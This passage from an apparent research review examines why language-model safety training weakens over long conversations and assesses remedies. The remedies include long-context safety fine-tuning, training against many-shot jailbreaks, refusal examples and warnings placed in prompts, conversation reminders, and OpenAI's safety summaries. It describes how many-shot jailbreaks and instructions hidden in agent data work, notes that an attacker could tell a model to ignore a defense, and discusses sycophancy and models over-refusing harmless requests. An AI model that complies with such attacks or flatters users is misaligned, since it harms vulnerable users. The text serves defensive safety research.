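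Memory features can have the same effect without any action by the user. Model updates also make logs that span months harder to interpret. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, so a change in ChatGPT's behavior that month could reflect the new model rather than a longer conversation. Sycophancy adds another difficulty, because a model that agrees too readily in its first reply will do more damage over 500 replies even if its behavior never gets worse.

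### Data that developers could release

Developers could separate many of these causes with records they probably already have. For a random sample of conversations, along with all those that their safety systems flagged, they would need to release:

- the number of tokens and turns before each reply, and how much of that text the model actually received
- the model version, the system prompt and any stored memories in use at that point
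- labels for the risk in the user's message and the safety of the reply, with the error rates of whatever assigned them
- an anonymous code linking conversations by the same person, to allow comparisons within one person's history

Most of this does not require publishing private conversations. Mehta and colleagues fitted their model using only a yes-or-no label for each message. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymized reports of harm with independent researchers through secure repositories, and to include borderline cases where no one reported harm.

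The most useful evidence would come from companies replaying their own chatbots' conversations internally. Engineers could take a risky message from late in a real conversation and generate many replies to it with the full history, with only the last few turns, with no history, and with the earlier text replaced by harmless conversation of the same length. They could hold the model version and memories fixed and publish only the rates of unsafe replies. If the harmless history raised the rate as much as the real one, length would be the likely cause. The recent content would be the likely cause if the last few turns alone raised the rate nearly as much as the full history.

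The lawsuits may make some records public, because the coordinated cases share a discovery process. But the plaintiffs' chats would again be a sample of the worst outcomes, so the court would also need OpenAI's internal tests or data on ordinary users.

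## Attempts to make safety training hold in long contexts

Trials of remedies can help show why safeguards fail, because each remedy targets a particular cause. Logs of real conversations can't show this. If models fail because their safety examples were short, training on long examples should help more than training on the same examples without the extra text. If a written rule has less effect the further back it is in the conversation, repeating it near the end should restore its effect. These tests are imperfect because a strong enough warning could make a model cautious whatever the original problem was, so it matters whether the model still answers harmless requests.

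### Training on long safety examples

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test, in a later version of their paper on *LongSafetyBench*. They built a training set called *LongSafety* (not the benchmark of the same name by Lu and colleagues), with 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Each example contains a long text, a request and a safe answer. In some, the text is harmless and only the request is a problem. In others, part or all of the text is harmful. The team fine-tuned six open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with a limit of 32,000 tokens per example, so they must have shortened or left out many examples.

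To find out whether the long text mattered, the researchers made a second version of the set with the same requests and answers but no long text. They compared both versions with two public collections of short safety examples, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. In every case, they mixed the safety data half and half with general long-context examples. The table shows how often two of the models then chose the safe answer in LongSafetyBench's multiple-choice questions:

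| Safety data used in fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF (short) | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails (short) | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' set without the long texts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Huang and colleagues' set with the long texts | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a developer can't get long-context safety by combining short safety data with general long-context training. The public collections barely changed the scores, which supports this conclusion. But the short version of the team's own data produced nearly two thirds of the full gain in both models. Most of the benefit therefore came from the kinds of request and answer in the training set, and the long texts added only four or five points. With about 1,000 questions, a difference that small is close to what chance could produce in either model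 alone, though it appeared in both.

Better reading may explain Qwen's extra safety gain. It scored 46.8 on LongBench, a test of general long-context ability, after training with the long texts, compared with 39.3 after training without them. Better reading is a less likely explanation for Llama, whose safety score rose although its LongBench score was two points lower with the long texts than without.

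Training on the long examples also helped with short prompts. On a set of short harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaking techniques, Llama's safety score was 33.7 after training with the long examples and 13.8 after training without them. Qwen's scores were 35.7 and 14.7. This may be because jailbreaks also surround a harmful request with distracting material, so a model that has practiced finding the request in a long document is better prepared to find it in a jailbreak.

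Some of the improvement on LongSafetyBench may be unrelated to safety. When Huang and colleagues trained models on only the long version of their training set, Qwen's score on easy multiple-choice science questions rose from 60.0 to 71.8, and Llama's rose from 63.5 to 71.6. Safety examples teach no science, so the models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions, the format that the safety test also uses. All six models also improved more on types of task that were missing from the training set (by 7 to 23 points) than on types it included (by 4 points at most, with one model getting worse). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the training generalizes, but the same result would be expected if much of the gain came from better test-taking. Better test-taking would not explain the difference between the long and short versions, however, because the long version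 gave no advantage on the science questions.

The paper also reports gains at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, beyond the 32,000 used in training. At the 128,000-token setting, Qwen2.5 7B improved by 15 points, about as much as at 32,000, while Llama 3.1 8B improved by only 1.4. But these settings appear to be upper limits, with longer inputs cut to fit. The average test question is about 42,000 tokens long, so most questions at the highest setting were probably far shorter than 128,000 tokens. The results are fair evidence that the effect of the training carries over to somewhat longer inputs, but weak evidence that it holds for inputs that nearly fill the context window.

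The training seems to need little data. Safety scores stopped rising after about 400 training steps of eight examples each, or 3,200 examples. At 32,000 tokens each, that is at most about 100 million tokens, or 0.2% of the 50 billion that the Allen Institute used for the smaller of its long-context extensions of Olmo 3. Cost is therefore unlikely to be stopping developers from training on long safety examples. The main uncertainty is whether the training improves what models write, since the test only asked them to pick an option. The main results also don't show how often the trained models refuse harmless requests about long documents.

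### Training against many-shot attacks

Anil and colleagues' targeted training left the exponent of the power law unchanged, but other developers and researchers report more success. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, fine-tuning on examples of safe behavior after unsafe demonstrations effectively neutralized attacks with as many as 256 shots. Outside tests of Llama 3.1 8B had mixed results. Chen and colleagues made the attack work with 64 or fewer shots, as did Ackerman and Panickssery, but Kim and colleagues, who marked the speakers with plain text labels, failed with 512.

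These results make more sense if the training taught Llama to resist only some layouts of the attack. The gap in its safety training would then have more to do with the format of the examples than with their number. Ackerman and Panickssery found the same limit when they trained Llama without examples of invented role labels.

Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment is also the best check on the side effects of such training, including the loss of useful in-context learning that Anil and colleagues feared. They kept all their training and test prompts within 8,192 tokens. To test in-context learning, they gave the model up to 64 examples of a simple puzzle, without instructions, and it had to work out that it should label each digit in a row of ones and zeros as odd or even. The trained model did as well as the original. But the training data had included some number-sequence puzzles to protect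 this ability, so the test doesn't show that a model would learn as well as before from other kinds of examples, such as samples of a company's writing style.

The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded alarming, and its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.85 to 7.73, well within the margin of error. It did clearly worse only in long, harmless conversations. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred each model's replies in these conversations. The remaining cases had no consistent winner.

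| Conversation before the final request | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all refused (second set of questions) | 67–70% | 11–15% |
| Unrelated friendly exchanges | 20–23% | 52–59% |
| Real conversations with chatbots | 18–22% | 53% |

When they rated each reply separately, the judges found both models' replies equally appropriate. The difference was mainly in style. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied harmless conversations in the training data would fix this.

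Ackerman and Panickssery had less success when they changed activations directly. Every vector they tried against many-shot attacks either did too little or also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. Activation capping, however, worked against persona-based prompts.

Training on conversations that build toward harm also gives partial protection against many-shot prompts. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way, one with a method called MTSA and the other with one called MUSE. The success rate of many-shot attacks fell from 63.5% to 28.0% with MTSA and 25.0% with MUSE. MUSE also raised refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 28% on one test, so some of its resistance may come from a general tendency to refuse.

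### Warnings and examples of refusal

Text added to a prompt can work better than training. In the 2024 study of many-shot jailbreaking, Anil and colleagues tried two such defenses on Claude 2.0. The first put 20 examples of harmful questions being refused before the attack. The second put a paragraph before the attack warning that the coming question might be a trick and that Claude was free to refuse. It also added a one-sentence reminder of Claude's principles after the final question. With 205-shot prompts about deception, the examples of refusal lowered the attack success rate from 61% to 54%, while the warning and reminder together lowered it to 2%.

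The refusals had a weak effect, about what one would expect if each canceled one harmful example. In the study's main results, the success rate for deception rose from 51% to 73% between 128 and 205 shots, or nearly 6 points per 20 shots. Adding 20 refusals lowered it by 7 points. The match may be a coincidence, because the test's 256 questions were spread over all categories, and probably far fewer were about deception.

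It is tempting to conclude that models respond better to instructions than to examples. But the two defenses also differed in position, since only the warnings included text after the attack. Chen and colleagues later separated the two factors by adding the same single refusal to different parts of a many-shot prompt for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Position of one example of refusal | Attack success rate, HarmBench | Attack success rate, AdvBench |
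|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final question | 4.2% | 4.5% |

One refusal at the end worked far better than the ten refusals in a standard version of the refusal-example defense, which lowered the HarmBench rate only to 55.0%. Much of the gap in the 2024 study could therefore come from the text's position rather than its form. Nobody appears to have tested Claude 2.0 with only the first warning or only the last, a test that would have settled the question for that model.

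The single refusal kept the success rate at or below about 4% for prompts of 32 to 256 shots. Such an easy recovery suggests that the model still had the tendency to refuse, and that the most recent text had a very large influence on whether it acted on that tendency. This is hard to reconcile with the simple Bayesian calculation, in which a refusal should count the same wherever it appears in the prompt. Chen and colleagues explain the effect by comparing the harmful examples to many small, scattered updates and the refusal to one large, concentrated update. This explains why one refusal can outweigh 256 harmful examples, but not why it fails to do so when placed at the beginning of the prompt.

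With the same refusal added, Llama evidently still answered harmless questions, even though the final question was no longer the last thing in the prompt. Its score on school math problems changed only from 78.1 to 77.8, and its false refusal rate on one test rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. A more serious concern than the placement is that the attacks were not designed to get around the defense. An attacker who knew about the added refusal could tell the model in advance to ignore it.

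### Safety instructions for long documents

Warnings also help when the context is a document rather than a series of harmful examples. Lu and colleagues added two safety prompts from earlier research to the *LongSafety* benchmark. Self-Reminder reminds the model to answer responsibly, and Goal Prioritization tells it to put safety ahead of other goals. The last column below corrects for the benchmark's stricter counting when there is a document, again assuming two independent answers.

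| Model | Safe with document, no safety prompt | With Self-Reminder | With Goal Prioritization | Expected with Goal Prioritization if the document had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 87.4% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.1% | 76.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 60.2% | 84.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 87.4% |

Lu and colleagues emphasize that models remained less safe on long inputs than on short ones, and they recommend fine-tuning on long-context safety data. For GPT-4o, though, the remaining gap is small enough that the counting rule could explain it. The two smaller open models still seem to be somewhat less safe when given the document.

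These gains suggest that the models could usually recognize the problem but didn't act on it without a prompt, much as GPT-4.1 did with harmful requests split into fragments. An instruction to be careful wouldn't help much if a model couldn't connect the request with the document, unless it made the model refuse almost everything. Lu and colleagues' results don't include harmless requests about the same documents, so they can't rule out that kind of blanket refusal.

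### Reminders during a conversation

As a conversation grows, a warning at its start gets farther from the latest message, so some developers insert new ones along the way. Research on this has mostly measured whether models stay in character or keep to their goals, rather than whether they keep refusing harmful requests. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' drift leveled off over many turns, and that reminders of the goal made it level off at a lower point.

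*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared different kinds of reminders in 1,200 simulated conversations. Without reminders, the models' score for the assigned behavior fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full description of the persona, or asking the model to reflect on it, slowed the decline by 22% to 38%. Giving instructions about specific behavior when the model had drifted too far slowed the decline by 87%.

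Repeating the original description worked less well than telling the models what to change, which suggests that distance from the description was not the only problem. The models' own recent replies may also have become a pattern for them to follow. However, some of the conversations contained only three reminders, so the description's effect could have weakened again between them.

A reminder can also protect agents from instructions that an attacker has hidden in their data. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) examined 111 runs in which Qwen3 models had carried out such an instruction, and found that a one-line warning just before the harmful step was an effective defense. In 32 ordinary runs with the same warning, the 14-billion-parameter model still used a tool every time and chose the same function in 94% of cases. The study tested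 warnings close to the decision and did not vary the length of the run.

### Anthropic's long-conversation reminder

Anthropic has used a reminder of this kind in Claude. An unofficial copy of Claude's system prompt in Mintlify's *Injection Attempts* lists a "long_conversation_reminder" among several messages Anthropic may add to a chat when a classifier or another condition triggers them. The text users have published under that name covers more than safety. It tells Claude not to support self-destructive behavior, not to begin replies with praise, and not to use emojis unless the user does or asks for them.

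The choice of topics fits evidence from long conversations with distressed users, in which flattery and agreement were much more common than instructions for self-harm. It also fits the finding that specific instructions work better than a general restatement of character. But Anthropic does not appear to have published any measurement of the reminder's effect.

An opinion article in UX Magazine describes users who said that every extended conversation with Claude eventually turned into a discussion of the reminders. The article objects that users could see the safety system, whereas content filters are usually hidden, and that Anthropic seemed to treat a long conversation as a problem in itself. These reports come from annoyed users and don't show how common the experience was.

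A reminder triggered by length reaches everyone who has a long conversation, including a programmer who has sent 200 messages about a database. If one long conversation in 1,000 involves a person at risk, 999 people receive the reminder for every one who might need it. A reminder triggered by signs of distress would avoid most of these unneeded reminders, but it would miss people whose distress the classifier doesn't recognize.

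Some odd interruptions don't come from the reminder. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) describes a habit that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand. OpenAI took a different approach in 2025, showing users messages that suggest a break and leaving the model's instructions unchanged.

### OpenAI's figure of 95%

Two months after acknowledging that its safety training may degrade in long conversations, OpenAI reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had created a new set of difficult long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. In a test with users who asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, it found that the October version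 of GPT-5 was safer and that its safety held up better as conversations grew.

That comparison implies that the earlier model's safety had declined more with length, so it is one of the few signs that OpenAI based its original statement on a test. The company did not give the number of conversations, their length in tokens or turns, or the earlier model's score in the text. It also did not define reliability, which could refer to individual replies or whole conversations. The model would be far safer if 95% of whole conversations went well than if 95% of individual replies were safe. In the second case, a conversation with 20 risky messages would have only a 36% chance of going entirely well, assuming failures were independent.

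OpenAI cautions that it chose hard cases for its tests, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. On a broader set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new GPT-5 complied with the company's policy 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The new model scored higher on long conversations, but the two sets contain different conversations, so this doesn't mean that length made the model safer.

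Whether a reply is safe is also partly a matter of judgment. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A score above 95% therefore reflects one reading of the company's policy, and other experts might have scored the same replies lower.

### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI announced further training to help ChatGPT notice warning signs that emerge gradually. It also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate model writes the summaries in rare, high-risk situations, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The work covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

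| Test scenario | Improvement in safe responses, suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe responses, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not publish the rates before or after the change, or say whether the gains are relative, though the wording suggests they are. A relative gain of 50% would raise a rate of 40% to 60%, while a gain of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90%.

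Even without the baselines, the first figure implies that before the update ChatGPT failed to give the intended safe response in at least a third of the self-harm tests with one long conversation. A rate can't exceed 100%, so a relative gain of 50% requires a starting rate of 67% or less, and a gain of 50 percentage points requires a starting rate of 50% or less.

This result is surprising because the company had reported over 95% reliability seven months earlier. The most likely explanation is that the two tests measured different things. The October test of self-harm instructions used plainly dangerous requests, while the May tests focused on requests that look ordinary unless they are read alongside what the user said earlier. Models also did much worse when they had to infer a harmful purpose from fragments than when it was stated outright, so a large difference between the two tests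 would not be unusual.

The remedy therefore addresses a different failure from the weakening safeguards that OpenAI described in 2025. In the May scenarios, a model could fail even with perfectly stable safety training if it overlooked an earlier message or never received it. For risks spread over several conversations, the problem is too little context rather than too much, and the summary supplies what is missing. Unlike the summaries that cause agents to lose their rules, this one serves only to preserve the safety-relevant facts.

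OpenAI does not separate the effect of the summaries from that of the additional training. Comparing the new model with and without the summaries would show how much of the gain came from having the information and how much from using it better. OpenAI graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat someone as dangerous in a later conversation. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

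### What developers' tests cover

A single-message safety test can't reveal a failure that appears only after many messages. Anthropic uses single-message tests for part of its work on suicide and self-harm. It gives Claude three kinds of artificial messages: clearly concerning requests, harmless ones such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as fiction. Anthropic also runs its evaluations without Claude's system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies.

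Testing a model without its system prompt helps show whether safety training holds, because the prompt's rules can't hide a weakness in the model. But the results don't reflect the product people use, which includes the prompt. Repeating the evaluation with the system prompt, and then with the long-conversation reminder added, would show how much each contributes to safe behavior.

Many of the results that companies publish for very long inputs, such as the GraphWalks scores in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, measure ability rather than safety. OpenAI reports safety results for long conversations but not how long the conversations were, so the results can't show at what length any decline begins.

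Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 is more informative in that it gives the size of the attack. The most useful addition to any of these tests would be a short version of each case. Suppose a model answered 95% of risky messages safely in long conversations. If it answered 99% of the same messages safely on their own, the long conversations made failures five times as common, but if it answered 95% safely on their own, they made no difference to the overall rate.
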